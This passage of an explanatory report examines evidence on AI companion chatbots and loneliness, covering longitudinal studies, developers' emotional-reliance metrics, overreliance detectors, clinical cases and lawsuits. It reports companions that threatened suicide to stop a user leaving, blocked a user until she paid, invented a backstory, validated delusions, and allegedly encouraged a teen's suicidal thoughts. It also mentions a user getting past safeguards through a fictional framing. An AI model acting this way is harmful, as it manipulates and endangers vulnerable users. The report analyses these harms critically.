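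The researchers asked about events such as moving house, breaking up and having a child, in case one of these caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. After a breakup, people tended to feel less connected but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the link. Causes that are harder to put a date on, such as depression, could still explain it.

If loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to loneliness, the two could reinforce each other in a spiral. The strength of the spiral would depend on the sizes of the two links, and the paper's abstract gives only their directions. Suppose a 1 SD increase in either one raised the other by 0.1 SD four months later. A person who became 1 SD lonelier would then use chatbots 0.1 SD more after four months, which would make her only 0.01 SD lonelier four months after that. Both links would have to be much stronger to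 produce a real spiral. Hedrih reports that average social use didn't change significantly over the year, which is some evidence against a spiral affecting most users, though it could still affect a few.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) followed much more committed users. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, half of whom had been on it for more than a year, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The participants were similar to those in the group's earlier survey and answered much the same questionnaires. Some may be the same people, so we shouldn't count the two studies as independent confirmation of each other.

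People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, and to be more willing to confide in it. Among the 331 people still using it, the number who described their relationship with it as involving companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). So someone might have installed the app to pass the time and ended up with a companion. But these figures leave out the 108 people who had stopped using it by then, who may never have grown attached to it.

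Among people who started the year with similar wellbeing and app use, those who used the app one standard deviation (SD) more intensively had wellbeing 0.08 SD lower at the second survey. On a bell curve, that is about the difference between the 50th and 47th percentiles. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.14 SD, so the link could be close to zero. The results for companionship and confiding were similar in size, and not all were statistically significant.

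The researchers also asked, at the second survey only, how much time people spent with others in person. They used the answers to test whether displacement explains the link. This is called mediation analysis, and for intensity of use it goes like this:

1. People who used the app one SD more intensively spent 0.17 SD less time with others.
2. People who spent one SD more time with others had wellbeing 0.14 SD higher.
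3. Multiplying the two gives 0.024, the part of the link that runs through time with other people.
4. The part that doesn't run through it is 0.06.

Lost time with people therefore accounts for a little under 30% of the link. According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" these links. This stronger claim seems to rest on the remaining 0.06 not being statistically significant (p = 0.074), but 0.06 is more than twice the part explained by lost time with people. Among the 331 people still using the app, the unexplained part was larger (0.11 SD) and statistically significant.

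Even the 30% may not be an effect of the app. Suppose Ruth meets someone in October and has mostly stopped using the app by Christmas. In the second survey, she reports little use, plenty of company and high wellbeing. Her answers add to the evidence that the app displaces time with people, although she uses it less because of her new relationship. Without knowing how much time people spent with others at the first survey, researchers can't tell whether the app reduced that time or having more company reduced app use.

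The study also isn't a full cross-lagged panel, because its equation for later use leaves out earlier wellbeing, so it doesn't test whether unhappy people turned to the app more, as Folk and Dunn found isolated people do. The main result uses measures of use and wellbeing from the same survey, so someone having a bad month would tend to report both heavy use and low wellbeing. Adding the study's direct and indirect links between use in the first survey and wellbeing in the second gives something closer to a cross-lagged estimate, about 0.06 SD lower wellbeing for each SD of use.

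To check whether the timing mattered, the researchers simulated people's app use between the surveys by mixing their answers from the two. The link stayed negative in every version, which is reassuring about its direction, but it got weaker as the mixture moved towards the first survey. We would expect this weakening if bad months explain part of the result. A mixture of two measurements also adds no new information about what happened between them.

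The time question would also have missed Ruth's loss. It counts only in-person contact, including with colleagues, and its highest answer is more than three hours a day. Ruth works in an office, so she would probably give that answer whether or not she still phoned her sister in the evenings.

About 63% of the original participants didn't come back, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website where they were recruited. Heavier users were less likely to return, with the odds falling by more than a third for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. The researchers adjusted for each participant's estimated chance of returning, but this can only correct for factors they measured.

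Mean life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second. People with low wellbeing were more likely to return, so the difference is easy to misread as a large fall in life satisfaction.

### Before and after the first mention of Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, collected Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before each person first mentioned the app to a year after, and compared them with posts by similar people who hadn't mentioned it. This meant they didn't have to rely on people coming back for another survey. They also interviewed 18 users.

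The comparison subtracts the change among the other users from the change among Replika users. Suppose posts about loneliness rise from 4 in every 100 to 7 among Replika users, and from 4 to 5 among the others over the same period. Something beyond what affected both groups seems to have added 2 posts in every 100 among Replika users. Because the posts already existed, users didn't have to remember how they felt a year earlier, and they couldn't guess what the researchers hoped to find.

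Aalto University summarized the study's mixed results in the headline *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in the article that the effects depend heavily on context and that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

The main weakness is that people don't start using Replika on a random day. Someone who installs it the week her husband leaves will write more about loneliness that year, whatever the app does. Researchers can match her with someone who wrote similar posts beforehand, but probably not with someone whose husband also left that week. A user's first post mentioning Replika may also come long after they started using it. And people may post more about loneliness without being lonelier. If talking to Replika made a reserved man readier to admit that he was lonely, his posts would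 look worse just as he was starting to do better.

### Who does better and who does worse

The table compares the sizes of the main links.

| Study | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, single survey | People whose main use was companionship, and people with other main uses | Wellbeing 0.48 SD lower |
| Zhang and colleagues, over a year | One SD more intensive use at the second survey | Wellbeing 0.08 SD lower |
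| Zhang and colleagues, over a year | One SD more intensive use at the first survey | Wellbeing about 0.06 SD lower a year later |
| Folk and Dunn, over a year | More social use four months earlier | More isolated; no clear change in social connection |
| Sahandi and Banks, single survey | People with the closest bonds to an AI, and those who treated it most like a tool | 1.4 points less lonely on a seven-point scale |

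The drop from 0.48 to 0.08 is partly due to different units, because 0.48 is a difference between two groups and 0.08 is measured per standard deviation of use. Converted to the same units as the smaller figure, 0.48 becomes about 0.15. The closest match in the year-long study, for companionship use, is 0.06. So more than half of the gap in the single survey may have already existed a year earlier, though the two studies measured companionship slightly differently.

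The users in the bottom row seem to do best. About 6.5% of Sahandi and Banks' participants had an intimate bond with their AI, and they averaged 2.6 for loneliness, compared with 4.1 among those who treated it most like a tool. Participants talked to their AI for about five and a half hours a week on average, almost exactly as much as Ruth does, and those who talked longer weren't clearly lonelier. But the intimate group contains only about 30 people, and nobody knows how lonely they were before. People who bond easily may also have more friends, and people who were still lonely after using the AI may have given up on it before becoming close to it.

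The findings on lonely people also conflict. *Living with AI Companions* and Folk and Dunn's study both suggest small losses, but neither is specifically about people who were lonely at the start. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. Differences between products may explain some of the conflict. Three quarters of Sahandi and Banks' participants named a general-purpose assistant as their companion, while Character.AI has a lot of romantic role-play.

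The same chatbot may also help and harm a lonely person at once. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a student might feel less lonely because the AI reassures her, but might also get so used to easy conversation that people make her more anxious, and end up lonelier. If both happen, they will partly cancel out, and a survey that measures only loneliness could find almost no effect.

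Displacement, at least, should harm the housebound man less than Ruth, because he has so little human contact to lose, but that doesn't show that an app helps him. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn thinks that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and that these people may be more vulnerable to becoming isolated.

What people use the chatbot for probably matters as well. The same article describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, while the others talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. If Ruth spent her 45 minutes working out how to tell her sister she is lonely, and then rang her, most of these surveys would record the same heavy, confiding use as if she had talked to the app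 and gone to sleep.

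## What developers measure in real use and in model tests

The company behind Ruth's app has her conversations, so it can find out what she uses the app for. It also knows how often she comes back, and it can try a new version on thousands of people at once, while outside researchers have to pay volunteers or ask people to donate their chats. Developers are therefore in the best position to find out whether their products leave users worse off, but whether they do depends on their goals and what they choose to measure.

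### Goals a company could miss

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a product that helps people and then lets them get back to their lives. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

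Ruth's app would do very well on return visits, but people also keep returning to harmful products such as cigarettes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. Much of this probably reflects usefulness, but use would also rise if some users were finding it harder to stay away.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to encourage reliance that isn't good for them. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while making clear that other sources of support matter too.

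Neither company's goals are empty, because for most of them we can say what failure would look like.

| Stated goal | What would show that the company had missed it |
|---|---|
| People leave having done what they came for (OpenAI) | A day later, many users say they hadn't |
| The product doesn't try to hold people's attention (OpenAI) | Many users say they regularly stay longer than they meant to |
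| People rely on the chatbot only in ways they would endorse on reflection (Anthropic) | Users who see a summary of their own month wish they had relied on it less |
| People who get emotional support also have other good sources of it (Anthropic) | Users see and call people less than they would have with a different version |
| People leave feeling better off (Anthropic) | Mood is no better after a conversation than before |

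The goal in the bottom row is the easiest to measure and probably the easiest to meet. Sam, the chatbot in the UBC trial, would have met it even though students who talked to it ended up about as lonely as those who kept a diary. The goal about reflection is much more demanding, because Ruth would need to know something about her own habits to reflect properly. The company could send her a monthly summary, which might show that she talked to the app on 27 nights, for 44 minutes on average, and that on nine of them she mentioned meaning to ring her sister. If she read that and was content, her endorsement would count for much more than a five-star rating given at midnight.

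OpenAI also asks whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This is close to Stephen Darwall's idea that what is good for a person is what someone who cared about them should want for them. But the judgment depends a lot on how much of the use the caring person sees. A woman might read one of her sister's conversations and find it kind, then feel quite differently on learning there had been 300 like it.

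Companies don't always test what they say they are aiming for. Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing focuses on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy. Both are important, but a chatbot could do perfectly in both and still have users who rely on it more than they would endorse. Sharma and colleagues came closer in their study of Claude conversations, where they looked for exchanges that might lead people to act against their own values.

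Anthropic also lets other companies build products on Claude and give it a persona, within limits. Such a companion app depends on the goals of both companies, and the one that designs the companion may be the one that gets paid when Ruth stays subscribed.

### Sorting three million conversations

Until late 2024, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to The New York Times. Alongside the four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab then analyzed ChatGPT's records and reported the results in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

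For the records, the researchers wanted to know how often people use ChatGPT emotionally without anyone having to read private conversations. They had a language model answer questions about more than 3 million conversations instead, in four steps:

1. The model answers five broad questions about a conversation, such as whether it suggests loneliness or dependence on the chatbot.
2. If it answers yes to a relevant one, it goes on to narrower questions, such as whether the user expresses affection or the chatbot uses a pet name. There are twenty of these.
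3. A conversation counts as positive on a question if anything in it does.
4. For each user, the researchers work out what share of her conversations are positive.

In the sample prompt, a user tells ChatGPT that it is her best friend, and it replies "Neat!" The question is whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "sweetie". The right answer is no, even though the user may be attached to the chatbot.

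The third step can make long conversations look more emotional than they are. If the model classifies each message separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false positive, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Ruth's long evening conversations could be flagged even if she only discussed football. The researchers point out this bias and adjust for it in an appendix. For ChatGPT's live records, they also had the model classify each conversation as a whole, which should avoid most of the problem.

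They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of these people, the answer to most of the questions was positive in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, positive answers were common, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. So emotional use was concentrated in a small group even among heavy users, and we would learn very little about that group from an average across everyone.

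The researchers also fitted a trend line for each person who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group became steadily more emotional. The researchers say they can't tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives caused this. The falling lines are just as hard to interpret, because a woman who stops telling ChatGPT that she is lonely may have made friends or may have got bored of mentioning it.

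To check that the classifiers were detecting something real, the researchers compared the results with a survey that 4,076 users filled in. About 400 of them had held enough conversations in English for the comparison. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is mildly reassuring, though the survey appeared only on the website, voice mode was at first available only on phones, and people chose whether to answer.

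A classifier that looks for affection will also miss many conversations that might replace talking to other people. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times article about a document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper. According to the document, users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other problems between people. These figures are second-hand and OpenAI hasn't released them, so they may be off. If they are roughly right, about one conversation in 14 is about something Ruth might have asked her sister, and such a conversation can be completely businesslike.

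### What 0.15% of users means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The company looks for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

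OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so even 0.15% of them is more than 1.35 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* counted these users together with those who showed signs of planning suicide, and wrote of "millions".

The percentage is so small partly because it is a share of all weekly users, including those who only make practical requests, such as asking for a recipe. If a tenth of weekly users talked to ChatGPT about their feelings, and that tenth included everyone who showed signs of attachment, the rate within that group would be 1.5%. This figure is more useful to a company deciding how to handle emotional conversations.

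We also can't tell from a weekly figure how long attachment lasts. The total over a year would be 1.35 million people if the same people showed it every week, but about 16 million if a completely new group showed it each month. Relying on ChatGPT for three weeks after a breakup is very different from relying on it for 50 weeks, and OpenAI would have to follow individual users to know which is more common.

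Error is a bigger problem. OpenAI explains in a footnote that detecting such conversations is like testing for a rare disease. If only one person in 10,000 has it, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The rate a company reports depends on three things:

Reported rate = share of attached users detected × true rate + share of other users flagged by mistake × (1 − true rate)

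OpenAI's post doesn't give the two error rates, so we have to guess them. The values in every row of this table would produce a reported rate of 0.15%.

| Attached users the system detects | Other users it flags by mistake | True rate | People, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 0.38% | 3.4 million |
| 80% | None | 0.19% | 1.7 million |
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.13% | 1.1 million |
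| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 560,000 |
| Any share | 1 in 667 | 0 | None |

In the fourth row, the system is right about 999 of every 1,000 users who aren't attached. That is extremely accurate, but two thirds of the people it flags still aren't attached, because unattached users far outnumber attached ones. The true number could therefore plausibly be half a million or three million. Either would be a lot of people, but we shouldn't treat a change from 0.15% to 0.12% as very meaningful.

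There is little reported change to assess. The February 2026 update gives no new rate for attachment, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals only with suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI had already warned that future measurements might not be comparable with the first.

OpenAI's first report on teen use followed in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers the report, which found that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that under 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. That average is compatible with heavy use by a few. If 98 teenagers use it for 10 minutes a day and two use it for 200, the average is about 14 minutes.

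As evidence that its break reminders work, OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers' conversations paused or ended within five minutes of one. Some conversations would have ended anyway, so the reminder's effect depends on how many equally long conversations end in any given five minutes without one. If 45% do, the reminder did almost nothing, and if 10% do, it had a large effect. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of long conversations and comparing the two groups.

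### Scoring the replies

Developers also test models before releasing them, when there are no real users to measure. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance work roughly like this:

1. Staff collect difficult conversations, mainly ones in which existing models didn't reply well.
2. The new model writes the next reply. In a newer type of test, another model plays the user, so the conversation can develop over many messages.
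3. A third model judges whether the replies break OpenAI's policies, for instance by encouraging unhealthy dependence.
4. The score is the share that don't.

In OpenAI's example of the behaviour it wants, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is glad the user enjoys talking to it, but that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It also says that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

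This is a decent reply, and a grader would presumably pass it. But it includes a promise that ChatGPT can be there any time the user wants to talk, which is the kind of promise Lange warned providers about. It also ends with an interesting question, which Ruth would probably answer if she got this reply at 10:58. A reply that suggested ringing her sister tomorrow and said good night might do her more good, or it might leave her feeling dismissed and sleeping badly, and a grader that sees only the text can't determine which.

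OpenAI's scores on these tests have been high since late 2025. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 97%, against 50% for the August version. Mental health clinicians who compared its replies with those of the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies, which is still more than half as many as GPT-4o gave. We can't compare the two results directly because they use different baselines, but a score of 97% doesn't mean that the problem was nearly solved. The grading model applies OpenAI's own policy, so the score measures how well the chatbot follows that policy, not whether the policy is good for people.

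Experts don't fully agree on what makes a good reply. Across the sensitive topics OpenAI tested, its clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. If each had approved half the replies at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report published in August with an update to ChatGPT's models, gives more recent scores. In tests with simulated users, 96.1% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI treats the two as comparable because the difference wasn't statistically significant. It also saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

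The difference would matter if it were real, because these scores count single replies and a long conversation contains many. At 98.9%, about 28% of conversations with 30 replies would contain at least one that breaks the policy. At 96.1%, about 70% would. These figures assume that bad replies are scattered at random, but they probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant, at 96.5% against 98.7%, before two updates brought it back up. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to repeat the test with every new model, as OpenAI does.

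OpenAI's stricter policy for users under 18 also rules out romantic role-play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on the test for this age group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model did better on emotional reliance and the five other categories tested.

These percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT behaves badly in ordinary use, as OpenAI says repeatedly. In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes such tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations into which staff have put bad replies from earlier models. Testing dramatic cases is a sensible way to find faults, but it may have very little relevance to Ruth, who is polite, sleeps at night, and never says anything alarming.

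A more ordinary fault is pressing users to stay when they say goodbye. To test for it, a tester could tell a companion app good night in a few hundred different ways and count the replies that make her feel guilty, hint at a secret, or ignore the goodbye. To learn whether such replies matter, the company could randomly vary which real users receive them, measure how much longer those users stay, and ask them the next morning whether they were glad they stayed. Without that question, the company might count the extra minutes as a success.

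### Looking for overreliance in companion chats

We would most expect people to rely too much on chatbots in companion apps, and outside researchers have begun to build detectors for this. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. Three to five people then labelled each history, message by message.

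Separating the behaviours from the harms is an improvement because it lets researchers measure how often they occur together. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5%, or 12 histories. So most people who seemed to rely on the chatbot showed no sign of harm.

The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The two behaviours found in the most histories were treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and sharing one's private life with it. An example of the first is a user asking a chatbot for a story about its life as a spy. By this standard, Ruth showed signs of overreliance on her first night, as does almost anyone who plays along with a chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues caution that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

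The researchers also count as harms some experiences that may not leave users worse off than they would otherwise have been. Their example of dependency is a user who found it comforting to talk to her chatbot, Lexa, and thanked it for the relief. Nobody would have worried if she had thanked a friend in the same words. Another user said he hadn't realised how lonely he was until he started talking to the chatbot. The researchers count this among the negative emotions linked to the relationship, but noticing that you are lonely may be the first step towards doing something about it.

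A reply can follow good advice and still go badly. Lexa encouraged the same woman to see a therapist, and the woman answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The suggestion would get full marks on most tests. Anthropic has a related worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

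The researchers then tried to detect the 14 behaviours automatically, using three openly available language models. For 12 of them, at least one setup worked well enough by the researchers' own standard. No setup ever detected users saying that they had no need to talk to anyone else, or users compulsively returning to the chatbot. These two behaviours were also the rarest, with five examples and one respectively. They are also among the most useful for judging whether the app was crowding out the rest of someone's life.

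Even the successful detectors would be less reliable in real use, because the tests contained one real example for every four others, and most of these behaviours are much rarer in real conversations. For example, claims that the chatbot is the only one who can meet the user's needs came up 16 times in 12,726 user messages. If a detector caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, 90 of its 98 flags would be right in a test with 100 real examples and 400 others. On the full set of messages, only about 14 of its roughly 269 flags would be right. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their scores as accuracy in real use. They recommend acting on patterns that recur and build up. This should help because a detector is less likely to be wrong about the same person ten times than once, although a user's habitual phrasing could cause the same error every time.

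Patterns that build up over time are hard to study with these data. Only 63 people's histories had usable dates, and half of those covered a couple of hours or less. The researchers also left out histories that consisted entirely of role-play, because a character's feelings may not be the user's. That is reasonable, but role-play is a large part of what people do on Character.AI.

### What outsiders have checked

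The finding that a few people account for most emotional use has some independent support. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied different products and used human labellers, found that five of the 114 histories contained 61% of the messages showing signs of overreliance. OpenAI has published the questions its classifiers use, so other researchers can apply them to chats that people donate. But the company keeps ChatGPT's records in-house, so outside researchers can't rerun the original analysis.

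OpenAI's figure of 0.15% has had less scrutiny. OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians for the October 2025 work, and they helped by writing ideal replies, rating real ones and advising on the approach. They did not check the count of users behind the figure.

Common Sense Media ran an outside test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, using more than a dozen accounts it had created. According to Geo News, it found that parents often got alerts late or not at all when a teen account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Testing a few more accounts a week after linking them could settle this. The dispute is about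 crises, though, and whether a teenager is slowly giving up her friends is much harder to test with fake accounts, because no real teenager is using them.

Outside testing before release is clearly possible, because OpenAI already arranges it for other risks. For GPT-6 Astra, it worked with the security company Gray Swan to test whether hidden instructions could hijack the model. The emotional reliance tests in the same report are OpenAI's own.

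An outside firm that repeated those tests would still be checking only replies. Every method in this section, from the classifiers to the detectors, measures conversations, and Ruth's conversations don't show the calls she doesn't make to her sister. In the histories that Nguyen and colleagues read, the labellers recorded displacement once. Displacement may have been that rare, or people may seldom tell a chatbot what they would otherwise have done that evening.

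Developers already compare versions of their chatbots on real users, so they could also measure how those versions affect users' lives. OpenAI's researchers believe that people should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it, which seems right and still allows such experiments. The company could ask for volunteers, randomly give half of them a version that wraps up late-night conversations sooner, and ask everyone three months later how lonely they are and how many people they saw or called in the past week. With about 6,300 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. The two groups together would be about one in every 70,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

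## Reports from users, clinicians and courts

Conversations with a chatbot leave out most of a user's life, but users can describe the rest, and many users of companion apps have done so in surveys, interviews and online forums. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew while they talked to chatbots, and parents whose children used chatbots before dying have sued the companies. These reports include both the best and the worst outcomes that anyone has claimed for apparent care.

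### What one case can show

A single case can show that something happens. If a company claimed that its companions never try to stop people from leaving, one genuine screenshot of a companion begging a user to stay would disprove it. A good case also shows how something happens, because a transcript records what the user and the chatbot wrote, in order.

But individual cases can't show how often something happens, partly because we hear about some outcomes much more often than others. Suppose an app prevents 1,000 suicides and causes 100. Families, doctors and reporters might make half of the deaths public. A suicide that didn't happen leaves nothing to investigate, so perhaps one in 500 becomes known because a user mentions it in a survey. The public would then hear of 50 deaths and two rescues from a product that saved ten times as many people as it killed. Testimonials published by a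 company have the opposite bias.

A case also can't show what would have happened otherwise. If Ruth says the app got her through the winter, she is guessing how it would have gone without the app.

### People who say it helped

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty (3%) wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that at least once it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

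The researchers hadn't asked whether Replika had saved anyone's life. This makes the answers more believable, because the question would have invited people to say yes. But it also means that more than thirty people may have believed Replika saved their lives, and we don't know how many would have said, if asked, that it made their suicidal thoughts worse.

A bigger problem is that the survey missed some users. People who found Replika useless probably left within the first month, and anyone who got worse and died couldn't respond. Maples and colleagues warn about selection bias, and they had no comparison group of non-users. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so some of the thirty would probably not have attempted it even without the app. Still, if even three of them were right, Replika prevented three attempts among about a thousand students, which would be a large benefit.

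We also can't tell what helped them. At the time of the survey, in late 2021, Replika combined a language model with scripts, some written by clinical psychologists, and referred people to a crisis line if they used words associated with suicide or depression. Some students may have credited Replika with help that came from a person on the crisis line. Other products may handle a crisis much worse. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots in which none responded adequately.

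Isolated people often make more modest claims, which are easier to believe. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they turned to it because they were lonely, and four because a physical health problem limited their mobility and left them with little company. One was a 22-year-old alone in hospital. He knew he would have had no company that afternoon without Replika, and didn't have to guess what a year without it would have been like.

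*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a young autistic man who said his AI companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. When he complained that his family didn't understand his autism, the companion would reply that its own family had seemed to hate it for being autistic. The companion has no family, so he felt understood partly because of a made-up story. He had also tried to leave the app, but the characters' moving faces drew him back. The companion may help him and also be harder to leave than he would like.

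### Companions that resist a break-up

That study, from September 2026, covers 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults. Most also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study doesn't rely only on their memories.

One woman was dating a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. It told her not to wear a dress to a party because she would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is scared to try another AI relationship. Another woman's companion blocked her whenever they argued. Winning it back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay to continue.

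The researchers conclude that companies design these systems to hold on to their users. The excerpts don't prove this, because a language model playing a jealous man from a novel may write jealous threats even if nobody at the company wanted it to. To show intent, we would need to see the company's instructions to the model or how the company trained it. Whether the company intended the threat hardly matters to the woman who received it, and the company could stop such messages in either case.

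Six of the 16 relationships had already ended, so some people do manage to leave. That proportion is weak evidence of how often people leave, though, because the researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had posted about their relationships.

### Delusions that grow in conversation

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. By August 2025 he had received many emails from users, their relatives and journalists describing cases that seemed to fit. That year Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults who were already vulnerable. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", but it isn't a recognised diagnosis. Several psychiatrists object to the term because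 the reports mainly describe delusions, not other features of psychosis.

It is plausible that a chatbot could worsen delusions in the way proposed. People with psychosis have long believed that the television was sending them messages, but television programmes don't respond to what a viewer believes. An agreeable chatbot may accept the belief and add details. The delusion can become more elaborate overnight, and the chatbot's agreement can look like a second opinion supporting it.

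Lawyers for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the case continue. The judge decided only that it could run alongside a separate suit over the mother's death, not whether the allegations are true.

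Clinicians can rarely tell how much a chatbot contributed to a patient's illness. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom of the illness, because someone who is awake at four in the morning with an idea his friends are tired of hearing about may turn to a chatbot instead.

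Some cases will also be coincidence. Very roughly one person in 4,000 develops a psychotic disorder each year, and about half of American adults use chatbots, so around 30,000 American users a year would develop one even if chatbots were harmless.

Researchers could investigate this with a case-control study, for example by asking 500 newly ill patients and 500 similar healthy people how much they used chatbots in the year before the patients' first symptoms. If 30% of the patients and 20% of the others had been heavy users, the odds of heavy use would be 1.7 times as high among the patients. Asking about the time before the first symptoms would make it less likely that the illness had caused the heavy use.

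### What the courts have decided

The two best-known cases concern teenagers who died by suicide. The table gives their position in October 2026.

| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who died | Sewell Setzer, 14, in February 2024 | Adam Raine, 16, in April 2025 |
| What the parents allege | He became emotionally dependent on a chatbot character, which contributed to his death | ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods, and discouraged him from telling his parents |
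| What a court has found about the cause | Nothing | Nothing |
| Status | Settled in principle in January 2026 | Pending |

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a federal court in Florida, and in May 2025 the judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling settled that the chatbot is a product, which matters because product liability law doesn't cover services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that it was, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The judge was deciding whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so the ruling isn't evidence that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

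The case then ended without a trial. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed it after the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The newspaper Dawn reports that the terms are secret and that the settlements also cover suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. We can't infer much from the settlements, since companies settle even cases they expect to win to avoid an embarrassing trial.

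In the Raine case, both sides rely on Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before using it, and that he got around its safeguards by pretending to be writing a character. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that his "misuse" caused or contributed to the harm. All of this could be true even if ChatGPT also discouraged him from telling his parents. The referrals also make it hard to argue that ChatGPT failed to detect the danger, which limits how much they help OpenAI.

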